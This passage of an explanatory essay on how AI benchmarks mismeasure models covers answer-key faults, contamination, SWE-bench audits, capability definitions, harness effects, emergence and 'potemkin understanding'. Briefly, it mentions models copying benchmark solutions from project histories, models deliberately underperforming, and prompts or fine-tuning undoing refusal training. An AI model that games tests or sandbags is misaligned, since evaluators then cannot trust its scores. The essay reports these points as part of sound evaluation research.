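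Accuracy on one of the converted items rose from 0% to 96% (27 of 28 models). The old score was almost certainly wrong, but the new one may be too. Epstein points out that the data can't show whether the models knew the answer all along or the list made the question easier. A program that ignored differences such as capital letters and dashes would have marked only 25 of the 107 failures as correct. Most of the others were paraphrases that only a person could judge.

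Fixing one kind of error can introduce the other. Exact matching of free text rules out most lucky guesses but rejects good paraphrases. Having the model choose from a list of options avoids the paraphrase problem but makes lucky guesses more likely.

### Contamination

When a test item or a close copy of it is in a model's training data, the model can answer correctly from memory. This contamination raises scores, but the amount is hard to measure because most developers don't publish their training data.

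Researchers can search the web for benchmark items, assuming that anything online may be in the training data. Balepur and colleagues found 47% of TruthfulQA's items this way. The ten models they tested averaged 85% on the MMLU questions found online and 75% on the rest. Some of that gap may exist because popular study questions are also easier. Across all 12 benchmarks, the average gap was only about two points.

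New questions give a more direct test. A model that has learned the skill should do about as well on new items of equal difficulty as on the originals. Slightly harder images probably explain the drop in the ImageNet replication, but Cheng and colleagues' controls make harder items an unlikely explanation for the drop on new versions of AIME problems.

A test with fresh questions can also show no sign of contamination. Epstein published 30 of the AusClinBench questions and kept 112 secret. On average, the models scored 3.8 points lower on the published ones, so publication gave them no visible advantage. He doesn't claim that this rules out contamination, since the two sets could differ in difficulty.

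### The case of SWE-bench Verified

Several of these faults turned up in SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of AI coding agents, which work through a programming task in many steps. Each of its 500 items comes from the history of an open-source software project. Someone reported a problem, and a programmer fixed it and added tests for the fix. The model gets the report and the old code and must write its own fix, or *patch*, without seeing the tests. It passes if the tests for the fix now succeed and the project's older tests still do.

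OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an earlier benchmark. Engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept the best 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI therefore investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models, and reported its findings in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

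OpenAI had run its o3 model 64 times on the benchmark and picked out 138 tasks that it didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and a further team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details of the code that the description didn't mention. One set of tests for the program Pylint works only if the patch contains a function named `get_annotation`. A programmer could fix the problem perfectly well under any other name and fail.
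- In 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. The original fix for one task in SymPy, a mathematics library, had solved three separate problems. The model learns about one of them, but the tests cover all three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI chose tasks that had given a model trouble, so the 59.4% isn't an error rate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. If all 82 were impossible, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best models were already within three points of that.

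But some models passed tasks that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. One required the parameter `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, a web framework, had added the parameter in about version 4.1, which it had evidently learned from Django's published history. A model that remembers such a detail can pass a task like this when a better programmer who doesn't know it would fail.

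OpenAI looked for contamination more widely by having GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. Another model judged how much they revealed, and a further check made sure that GPT-5's questions hadn't given the answer away. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one fix, including line numbers, from little more than the task's ID. This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the material, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. OpenAI's conclusion that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark therefore goes somewhat further than its published evidence.

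Because OpenAI's audit examined tasks that a model had often failed, it was well placed to find false fails but not false passes. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for false passes. They used a language model to write stricter tests, partly by inventing patches that were subtly wrong but passed the old tests. They then retested 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 leading agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%), and the agents' scores fell by 14.6 points on average.

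It is less certain how many of those patches were really wrong. In one of the paper's main examples, 25 patches passed along a database password without converting it to text, and failed when the new test supplied a number as the password. That could be a bug, or it could be a requirement that nobody had mentioned, which is the fault OpenAI complained of. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and corrected those for 53 tasks, which were too closely tied to the original fix. But *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this figure counts faulty tasks, not good patches rejected. Earlier work had produced lower figures. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong.

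OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark built in much the same way. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected and presented an audit of 100 random tasks. Many of the tests barely checked the required feature. One required a wrong solution because the project's programmers had made a mistake that they corrected only later.

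OpenAI withdrew its advice on July 8, 2026, as The Stack reported in *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, some because their tests were too strict and others because they were too lenient. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones could contribute at most 70 points to a score, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests would explain some of those passes, and copying may explain others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

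### Do the errors average out?

The effects of bad items mostly do not average out of a benchmark score, even over hundreds of questions. However many items there are, wrong answer keys lower a strong model's score and lucky guesses raise a weak model's score, and the two effects cancel only by coincidence.

For rankings the reply is better. If two models have the same *f* and the same *g*, the formula gives

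$$\text{score}_1 - \text{score}_2 = (1-f-g)(a_1-a_2)$$

The better model still scores higher as long as *f* and *g* add up to less than 1, which they nearly always do, but the errors shrink its lead. With *f* = 0.05 and *g* = 0.25, a true difference of 3 points appears as 2.1, and an evaluator needs roughly twice as many items to detect it.

Grading errors can reverse the ranking of two models if they affect one model more than the other. Suppose model A can solve 80% of a set of programming tasks and model B can solve 78%. Overly strict tests reject 10% of A's correct solutions, because A tends to solve problems in unusual ways, but only 5% of B's. If the tests pass no incorrect solutions, A scores 72% and B scores 74.1%. Adding more tasks of the same kind would make this wrong ranking look more certain.

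Some faults seem to affect models fairly evenly. When Balepur and colleagues removed the contaminated items, or those with shortcuts, the ranking of their ten models did not change. But when they removed every item with two or more writing faults, such as ambiguous wording or implausible options, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. Removing the same number of items at random changed the ranking less. However, the faults were identified by language models, which agreed only moderately with human reviewers.

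Changes to the coding tests also affected agents unequally. Under Yu and colleagues' stricter tests, the leading agent lost credit for 83 tasks and fell from first place to fifth, while the runner-up lost credit for 60 and took the lead. *UTBoost* (2025) had earlier repaired the tests and the program that reads their results, which changed 11 of 45 places on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard.

Faulty tests don't explain every change in ranking, because the top entries were already close. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compared 29 pairs of top entries on SWE-bench Verified and found that the results could not reliably show which agent was better in any pair. When entries are this close, a few errors that affect some agents more than others are enough to decide which ranks first.

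## Can a model have an ability that its score does not show?

For years, language models had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry." The question is clear and the answer key is right, but the failure may not mean that the models couldn't count. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) likens it more to poor eyesight than to poor reasoning, because a language model has no direct access to the letters. Software first cuts the text into chunks called *tokens*, and "strawberry" may arrive as "str," "aw" and "berry."

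The false fails described so far came from bad answer keys and marking rules. A model can also fail an item that is marked correctly, because of something in the model or in how the evaluator asked the question. Whether the model still has the ability depends on what "having an ability" means.

### Success when the model "tries"

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried." They adapt this from a long-standing philosophical account of human abilities, and explain it with a man called Kevin who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin still has this skill even if he makes mistakes in a dark room. This suggests that a model has an ability if it succeeds reliably under at least some conditions, a rule that Harding and Sharadin think most machine learning researchers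 follow in practice.

But the rule is too generous, because it also credits memorized answers and shortcuts. Kevin might be sorting the vases by wear, and succeeding only because the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. A model can likewise give the right answer without using the ability being tested. If a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for 23 + 34, the correct answer is no evidence that the model can add.

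Harding and Sharadin therefore count only outputs on which the model "tries," which doesn't require it to have intentions. An output is an attempt at addition if the best explanation of it is that it is directed at adding. An evaluator can test this by changing the input in two ways. Replacing 23 with 24 changes the sum, so the answer should change, but replacing "+" with "plus" should leave the answer the same. The model told to output 57 fails this test because it would still output 57 after the number changed. A model that answers 58, and then 59 when the number goes up by one, passes the test, so it counts as trying to add even though both answers are wrong.

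An evaluator who follows their procedure decides in advance what counts as trying, discards the outputs that don't qualify, and calculates the success rate on the rest. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 items, tries the other 60 and gets 57 right. Its per-item accuracy is 57%, but its success rate when trying is 95%. The evaluator repeats this under several conditions, such as different prompts, and credits the model with the ability if it succeeds reliably under at least one of them.

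The word "reliably" excludes success by luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It could produce any correct answer, but almost nobody would say it can do the tasks. Harding and Sharadin set no general threshold for reliability, and for a harmful ability even one success may matter. They also warn that a high success rate means little if the model tried only a narrow range of items. In the example above, the 40 items the model refused might have been the hard ones.

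The account helps explain why some kinds of training and prompting change scores. Developers train chatbots on human preferences so that they refuse harmful requests, but clever prompts or a little further training can undo the refusals. Harding and Sharadin infer that preference training mostly changes whether the model tries, and leaves its ability intact. A model could also underperform on purpose. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) points out that a model able to draw the distinctions a task requires may decline to use them. Worked examples in a prompt help partly by showing the model which task to attempt, and this may explain some of GPT-3's higher MMLU score with five examples. Asking a model to reason step by step, by contrast, makes its attempts more likely to succeed.

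One difficult case is a model trained so thoroughly that no prompt could make it try a task. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it seems odd to say that it can do the task. Harding and Sharadin suggest an amendment, borrowed from the philosophy of human abilities, requiring that the model also have a practically available action that would lead to success.

### What can get in the way

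Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of *auxiliary factor*, meaning something outside the ability being tested that can make a capable model fail.

A model's score may not show an ability if the task makes an extra demand. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at handling grammar in deeply nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen then noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

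A limit on computation can also hide an ability. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat an internal processing step as many times as the evaluator allows. In one example, the model had to complete a sentence by filling in what was too big when someone putting glow sticks in jars needed larger jars. It favored "jars" after a few steps but switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks," after more. Similarly, reasoning models often solve harder problems if they can write more before answering.

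Finally, interference inside a model can keep its score low even when it has the ability. Researchers trained small networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 gives 2. The networks first memorized answers and later developed a general method. For a while, the memorized answers interfered with the method, so scores on new problems stayed low even though the networks had already learned it.

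Millière and Rathkopf criticize AI researchers for applying the distinction between competence and performance almost entirely to models' successes. When a model succeeds, researchers ask whether it used a shortcut or memorized the answer, but when it fails, they conclude that it lacks the ability. Psychologists question both successes and failures when they test people. Skeptics have some reason to check a model's successes more closely, because a system trained on much of the internet has unusual opportunities to succeed from memory. But that doesn't justify assuming that a model lacks an ability whenever it fails.

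### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared two ways of testing the same knowledge in three of Google's Flan-T5 models and three OpenAI models of the GPT-3 generation. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words. After "The keys to the cabinet," a model that has learned English grammar should give "are" a higher probability than "is." An evaluator can read those probabilities directly, or ask the model in words which continuation is more likely.

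Hu and Levy compared reading a model's probabilities with asking it questions. They tried both methods on word prediction, plausibility (does an archer release an arrow or an interview?) and 735 pairs of sentences such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied." Reading the probabilities nearly always worked at least as well as asking. The two methods agreed less as the question moved further from simple word prediction. When questioned, models that did better than chance were more accurate if they were shown both sentences together than if they were asked about each one alone.

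Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a question about grammar doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. They suggested treating the probabilities a model assigns to text as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. The linguist Roni Katzir had rejected any such division. He argued that a language model's behavior directly reflects its competence, and that extra time and resources don't help it, whereas a person can go back over a difficult sentence. Reasoning models have since weakened that argument, because extra time does help them.

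Hu and Levy's experiment used old models and gave them no worked examples, though examples might have narrowed the gap. Reading probabilities is also an easier test, because the model only has to assign a higher probability to one sentence than to another. Passing it shows that the model is sensitive to the grammar, but a student who wants to know which sentence is wrong needs the answer in words. Evaluators also often can't get these probabilities. OpenAI, for example, removed access to most of them for one of its models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper.

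### The software around the model

Current models often work as agents inside a *harness*, the software that gives them tools, manages the text they see and controls when they stop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software. The lower score alone would have understated what the model could do in a better harness.

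A poor connection between the harness and the benchmark can affect scores much more. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a case in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter linking it to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

But among harnesses that work properly, the differences may be small. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, compared harnesses running the same model and found gaps of 0 to 8 points, and only the largest was statistically distinguishable from zero. *What Does a Harness Buy?* reports that changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of a set of hard tasks, the same as running the same harness again. Some models did better in particular harnesses, but no harness was best for all of them.

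Harding and Sharadin argue that testing every model under identical conditions isn't automatically fair, because the same prompt may hold one model back and not another. They would compare models under the conditions that suit each one best. That fits their definition, but reporting only the best score from ten set-ups again rewards luck. This could easily happen on a small test. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing the harness moved one model's score by up to four tasks out of 15, while chance variation between runs was about two tasks. Evaluators should choose the set-up using one group of items and report the score on another.

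*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing models in several harnesses and reporting how much the conclusions change. On CORE-Bench Hard, the models ranked similarly across harnesses, with a reliability of 0.85. On OnlineMind2Web, the reliability was only 0.15, although that estimate was very uncertain. Someone who plans to use a particular model in a particular harness can test the two together, but the score then measures the combination rather than the model alone.

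### One success in five, or five out of five

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may fail an item once and pass it on the next try. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls a single failed item an observation rather than a diagnosis. Let *p* be the probability that a model succeeds on an item in one try. If the tries are independent, then in *k* tries

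$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad P(\text{all succeed}) = p^k$$

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* = 0.7 on each of *k* = 5 independent attempts, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%, and the probability of five successes is 0.7⁵, or 16.8%. An evaluator could therefore accurately report that the model almost always solves the problem or that it usually doesn't, depending on whether one success is enough or all five are required.

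Solving an item at least once in *k* attempts supports the claim that the model can produce a solution. This is useful when correct solutions are easy to recognize, as when a program can check a mathematical proof. It also matters when a single success would do harm. Solving the item in all *k* attempts supports the stronger claim that the model is dependable, which matters when nobody will check its work.

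One correct answer in *k* tries is poor evidence of ability if the model can guess. On a four-option question, blind guessing succeeds at least once in five tries 76% of the time, but in all five only 0.1% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore defines capability by the probability of success on each question. It sorts questions into three groups: those the model has practically no chance of answering correctly, those it answers correctly with at least a threshold probability chosen by the evaluator, and an uncertain group in between.

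Repeated tries can also distinguish between models with the same average score. Suppose a model scores 70% on a benchmark. It might have a 70% chance on every item, or it might always solve 70% of the items and never solve the others. If it always solves the same items, the share solved at least once in five tries and the share solved all five times will both be 70%. Repetition is also an easy way to test whether a model failed an item through bad luck. A model with a 70% chance on an item will fail a single try 30% of the time, but it will fail five in a row only about 0.2% of the time.

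### Why abilities can seem to appear suddenly

The same multiplication happens within a single answer if every step has to be right. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, the model has the same chance of getting each step right, and errors are independent. At 0.70 per step, it gets only 3% of the answers right (0.70¹⁰). At 0.90 it gets 35%, and at 0.98 it gets 82%. A model that gets most steps right can therefore look as if it can't do the task at all, and fairly steady improvement in per-step accuracy can look like a sudden leap.

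This mattered in a dispute over *emergent abilities*, which researchers had defined in 2022 as abilities absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. On some tasks, scores stayed near zero as models grew, then rose sharply. Some people worried that dangerous abilities might also appear without warning. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the scoring rules had probably produced these jumps.

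"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When only a completely correct answer counted, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as models got larger. When the same outputs were scored by how many tokens had to be added, deleted or replaced to reach the correct answer, performance improved smoothly. The paper also used more test questions, because a model with a 3% chance of answering each question correctly will score zero on a 20-question test more than half the time. With enough questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

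Schaeffer and colleagues next examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two marking rules, exact matching and multiple choice. Both rules are common, so that share alone is weak evidence that the rules caused the sudden gains. But when the researchers rescored Google's LaMDA models by the probabilities they gave to the options, the sudden gains disappeared. The researchers also produced sudden gains on purpose, using networks that recognized handwritten characters. These networks improved gradually with size, but their scores jumped when the researchers gave credit only for getting every character in a sequence right.

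Later work found sudden gains in ability that smoother measures don't remove, a possibility Schaeffer and colleagues had not ruled out. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models through training on MMLU and a second benchmark, C-Eval. The models' scores began to rise only after their overall error in predicting text had fallen below a certain level, even when the researchers measured the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers took models with different random starting points and trained them to add. The results fell into separate clusters even under a continuous measure of error.

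So marking rules explain many of the reported leaps, but probably not all of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly treats a claim of emergence as stronger if the leap survives a change of metric and prompt, among other checks. A score near zero on long problems is weak evidence that a model is far from being able to solve them. Partial credit can show how close it is, but not how often it gets the whole problem right. Someone who needs the whole sum right should care about the 35%, however good the individual steps are.

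### Can any failure be excused?

One objection to all these explanations is that they could make a claim of competence impossible to disprove, and such a claim would tell us nothing. Whenever a model fails, its defenders can say that it wasn't trying, needed more time or had the wrong harness. Harding and Sharadin's definition seems to make this worse, because it requires success under only *some* conditions, and nobody can test them all.

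Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, accept that failures don't always show a lack of competence, but they say that attributing a failure to something else requires independent evidence. Without it, people can invent explanations to protect any theory. They add that researchers rarely provide this evidence even for human beings. Grzankowski and colleagues similarly hold that a failure should lower our confidence that the model has the ability unless another explanation fits at least as well.

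We can support an excuse for a model's failure by testing predictions that could turn out false. If tokens explain why a model miscounts the letters in "strawberry," it should do much better when someone types the word with spaces between the letters, because each letter will then usually be a separate token. It should also be able to count other things that are already separate tokens. If it fails at these tasks too, the excuse is wrong. If the excuse is right, the failure doesn't rule out that the model can count, but the model still can't count the letters in ordinary words.

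The help must also not do the part of the task that is being tested. Millière and Rathkopf discuss analogy puzzles that use a shuffled alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse on these puzzles and inferred that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the puzzles also require counting positions in the alphabet, which models did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. Giving models a tool that only counts would test this reply fairly, whereas a model with no grasp of analogy could pass by running a program that solved the whole puzzle.

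Sometimes a failure remains after evaluators remove the obstacle, as it did when Nim Chimpsky learned signs but not syntax. *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (2026) reports a similar case in AI models. The models could use tools for the calculations, but all three that the researchers analyzed still often met the local requirements of a spatial problem without making the whole solution fit together. Another language model classified the failures, so the exact counts are uncertain, but difficulty with calculation can't fully explain them.

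Evidence from inside a model can help when changes to the test can't settle whether the model has an ability. In the modular addition experiments, researchers found the general method in the network's internal workings, which gave them a reason, independent of the failed answers, to blame interference. But Millière and Rathkopf caution that researchers can find a mechanism in a network that contributes little to what the network does.

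A claim that a model "can" do something is hard to refute, because someone may always find a better prompt. A claim that states its conditions is much easier to test. Carro and colleagues list the details that evaluators should specify, including the model's version and settings, its tools, and its budget of tokens or queries. For example, if a developer says that a model solves a certain kind of problem at least 90% of the time with a Python interpreter and 10,000 tokens, a fair test can show that this is false.

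The relevant conditions also depend on who is asking. Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect filter that blocks every harmful output. The model keeps its general ability to produce such outputs but lacks that ability as deployed. The same applies to useful abilities. A hospital that can't change a product's prompt or tools has little reason to care that the model would succeed with better ones. But someone assessing what the model could do if its weights were stolen has to consider better prompts and tools.

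## Do questions that test people's understanding also test a model's?

Many benchmarks, including MMLU and AIME, use questions from exams written for people. These exams test people's understanding well. Hardly anyone could pass a good game theory exam without understanding game theory, even though the exam contains only a tiny fraction of the questions the examiner could have asked.

Passing an exam may not show understanding in a model as it does in a person. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that we can rely on human exams to test models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. Its experiments suggest that models often misunderstand them in different ways.

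### Why a short exam works for people

Mancoridis and colleagues treat a concept as a set of rules for sorting things. "Haiku" is a concept because its rules separate haikus from other poems, while the year of Abraham Lincoln's birth is a fact. A person's *interpretation* of a concept is a function *f* that gives 1 to any text the person would accept as valid, such as a definition or an example, and 0 to any other text. The correct interpretation is called *f*\*.

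No examiner can check *f* on every possible poem. But people misunderstand haiku in only a few fairly predictable ways. Someone who thinks the three lines should have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get one haiku after another wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake. Let *F<sub>h</sub>* be the set of interpretations that people can hold. A *keystone set* *S* is a minimal set of questions that only a person with the correct interpretation answers correctly:

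$$\text{if } f \in F_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for every } x \in S, \text{ then } f = f^*$$

Suppose people only ever understood haiku in the first three ways below.

| Interpretation of "haiku" | Accepts a 5-8-5 poem? | Accepts a 5-7-5 poem about a lake? |
|---|---|---|
| 5-7-5 (correct) | No | Yes |
| 5-8-5 | Yes | No |
| Any three short lines | Yes | Yes |
| 5-7-5, but never with the letter "k" | No | No |

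Only the correct one of the three human interpretations rules out the 5-8-5 poem, so the question about that poem is a keystone set by itself. A model might hold the interpretation in the last row, which no person holds. It would then answer the keystone question correctly but reject a valid haiku about a lake.

Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages. A model has it if it answers every question in a keystone set correctly but still misinterprets the concept. Each case it gets wrong is a *potemkin*. Keystones are a valid test of models if *F<sub>l</sub>*, the set of interpretations that language models can have, equals *F<sub>h</sub>*, the set that humans can have.

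That condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. Models could make mistakes that people wouldn't without making an exam invalid, as long as those mistakes led to wrong answers on the exam. The exam is invalid only if models can have wrong interpretations that still give the right answers on it. To discredit an exam, a critic therefore has to show that models go wrong after passing it.

Mancoridis and colleagues doubt that a model's success on exam questions about a concept carries over to other uses of it, such as writing a haiku instead of defining one. This worry is separate from sampling error, since they accept that a model with 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on other questions from the same source.

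Some mistakes that models make look foreign to people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that had learned the name of a celebrity's parent but could not name the celebrity when given the parent. They reversed such facts easily when the prompt contained them. The survey also reports that GPT-4 decoded a simple code correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. People might find the unlikely sentence a little harder, but anyone who had mastered the code could decode both. Reasoning models do much better on such tasks, although the likelihood of the answer still affects their performance.

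### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues' main example is about rhyme. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explained that in an ABAB scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The researchers then gave it an ABAB poem whose first line ended in "out" and asked it to fill in the missing last word of the third line. It answered "soft." When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft," it correctly answered no. Mancoridis and colleagues think no human would give this combination of answers.

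To find out how common such failures are, the researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, nine came from game theory and eleven were psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. For the keystone, each model defined each concept, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the 224 definitions correct.

If a model's definition was correct, they went on to three tasks that required it to use the concept:

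- *Classifying* meant deciding whether an example fits the concept. For most concepts, the model saw five true examples and five false ones. For the biases, it read posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.
- *Generating* meant writing a new example under extra conditions. A prompt might ask for an example of a literary technique that involves friendship, uses dialogue and contains the word "gravity."
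- *Editing* meant changing an example so that it fits the concept or stops fitting it, for instance by filling a gap in a haiku.

The reported failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. (The conference version prints 0.44 overall for classifying, but the rates it gives for the seven models average 0.55.)

The classifying figure of 0.55 is twice the models' error rate, which was about 27%. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the rate so that 1 would stand for chance, since a model that guesses between "yes" and "no" is wrong half the time. The doubling is the usual correction for guessing in another form, so the scale is defensible, but a reader who takes 0.55 for an ordinary error rate will think the models did twice as badly as they did. The other two rates are not doubled, so the models did fail 40% of the time on generating and editing.

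### Do these failures show a wrong concept?

The study's biggest gap is that nobody gave the same tasks to people, so we can't tell whether people who define the concepts correctly would fail less often than the models, or how much less often. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that the tasks were not too hard, and print examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. But they picked those examples to support their reply, so we can't infer from them how often people would fail the other items.

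Some of the tasks look quite hard. For Pareto optimality, where nobody can gain without someone else losing, a model had to construct a game with nine possible outcomes and make an exact number of them Pareto optimal. Plenty of economics students could define the term and still get this wrong on a first try. According to the conference version, the graders also checked whether responses met the constraints, so a good example of the concept could fail for breaking a side condition. Two models failed every game theory item of this kind, while Claude 3.5 failed only 22% of them and none of the equivalent items on psychological biases.

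The labels for the biases are also uncertain. The correct answer for each Reddit post was the majority opinion of three psychologists, who had to decide from a few paragraphs whether the writer showed, for example, naive cynicism. A model that agreed with the minority was marked wrong. Averaged over the models, the doubled failure rate for classifying was 0.69 on biases and 0.42 in game theory, where the answers follow from definitions. Disputable labels probably explain some of that difference.

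Using a definition as the keystone is also a problem because students often memorize definitions they can't apply, which is why teachers set exercises. The conference version says that we would trust someone's grasp of haiku if they could both define it and give a few examples, yet the experiment asked only for the definition. If a definition isn't a keystone even for people, a model that gives one and then fails to apply it has not shown potemkin understanding in the paper's own sense, but the same failure that is common among students.

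Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated this objection and ran a further analysis, which included only models that did better than chance. They first required a model to define a concept correctly and answer up to four classification questions correctly. They then counted the model as understanding the concept if it answered ten more questions correctly. The share of concepts understood rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four classification questions added, which they call a modest gain.

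It is a better reply than the definition-only results, but ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard. If the questions were independent and equally hard, a model would need to get about 85% of them right to reach 0.19 and about 91% to reach 0.40. By this rough estimate, four extra questions cut the error rate from 15% to 9%. The larger keystone sets therefore worked better than the headline figures suggest, though many models that passed them still went on to make mistakes.

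The formal definition also treats any wrong answer as proof of a wrong interpretation. By that standard, a poet who once miscounted a syllable would not understand haiku. The rhyme example could easily be a similar slip. "Soft" nearly rhymes with "frost" and "lost," which end the second and fourth lines, so GPT-4o may have matched the wrong pair. It later recognized that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme. We would expect that from someone who understood the scheme and made a careless mistake, though Mancoridis and colleagues find it very strange.

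Slips are a less convincing explanation for the editing results in game theory. The researchers collected up to 90 edits from each model, and failure rates ran from 31% to 51%, which is too high to attribute to occasional slips. The models may have had the concept and failed at the arithmetic, but either way, a correct definition was a poor predictor of whether they could do the task.

### Models that disagree with themselves

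A model could have a wrong but stable interpretation of a concept, like the student who always writes 5-8-5, or no stable interpretation at all. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to produce five true and five false examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each example to the model that had written it and asked whether it fitted the concept. If a model offered "time" and "mine" as a slant rhyme, a pair of words with similar but not identical sounds, and later denied that they were one, its answers would be inconsistent.

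They doubled the rate of disagreement, again so that 1 would represent chance, and called the result *incoherence*. It averaged 0.22, meaning the models disagreed with themselves about 11% of the time, but scores varied widely. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 0.03, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 scored 0.64 and 0.61. Without those two, the average would have been 0.11.

These results also fit poorly with the theory, which treats an interpretation as a fixed function that gives each text one verdict. A model that accepts an example in one conversation and rejects it in the next doesn't have such a function, so it makes little sense to ask whether its interpretation matches a human one. It would be more natural to ask how often the model applies the concept correctly.

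In another automated test, the researchers started from MMLU questions that a model had answered correctly. For each one, the model wrote five related questions, answered them, and wrote a version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model then graded the answers in separate queries. The researchers counted a potemkin each time it failed to accept an intended correct answer or to reject one with an error. The average potemkin rate was 0.62. This rate is also doubled, so about 31% of the grades were not as expected.

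| Test | Reported rate | Share of failures or disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | about 27% |
| Generating examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Judging its own examples | 0.22 | 11% |
| Grading its own answers | 0.62 | 31% |

Mancoridis and colleagues call the 0.62 a *lower bound*. They reason that a model that marks its own answer wrong has misunderstood the concept, because either the answer was wrong or the model failed to recognize a right one. If the model approves a wrong answer, the test misses that misunderstanding, so the true rate must be higher.

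This holds only if every mistake in answering or grading comes from misunderstanding the concept, but many could have other causes. In the paper's example, a Claude model wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and then marked that answer wrong. It could have miscounted the generations rather than misunderstood what a cousin is. The grading prompt also told the model to reject any answer whose reasoning wasn't completely correct, which makes rejections over details more likely. If a model tried to make an answer wrong but left it correct, and later marked it correct, that would count as a potemkin even though the grade was right.

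The two automated tests also rank the models very differently. Claude 3.5 was among the most incoherent models on the first test but had the lowest rate on the second, 0.36. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed coherent on the first, at 0.09, but had the highest rate on the second, 0.86. If both tests measured poor understanding of concepts, we would expect their results to agree more closely. The 0.62 fairly measures how unreliably these models graded themselves, but it is not a lower bound on how many concepts they misunderstood.

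### Newer models

All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the keystone benchmark on 2026 models, but two studies from 2026 tested newer models for similar weaknesses.

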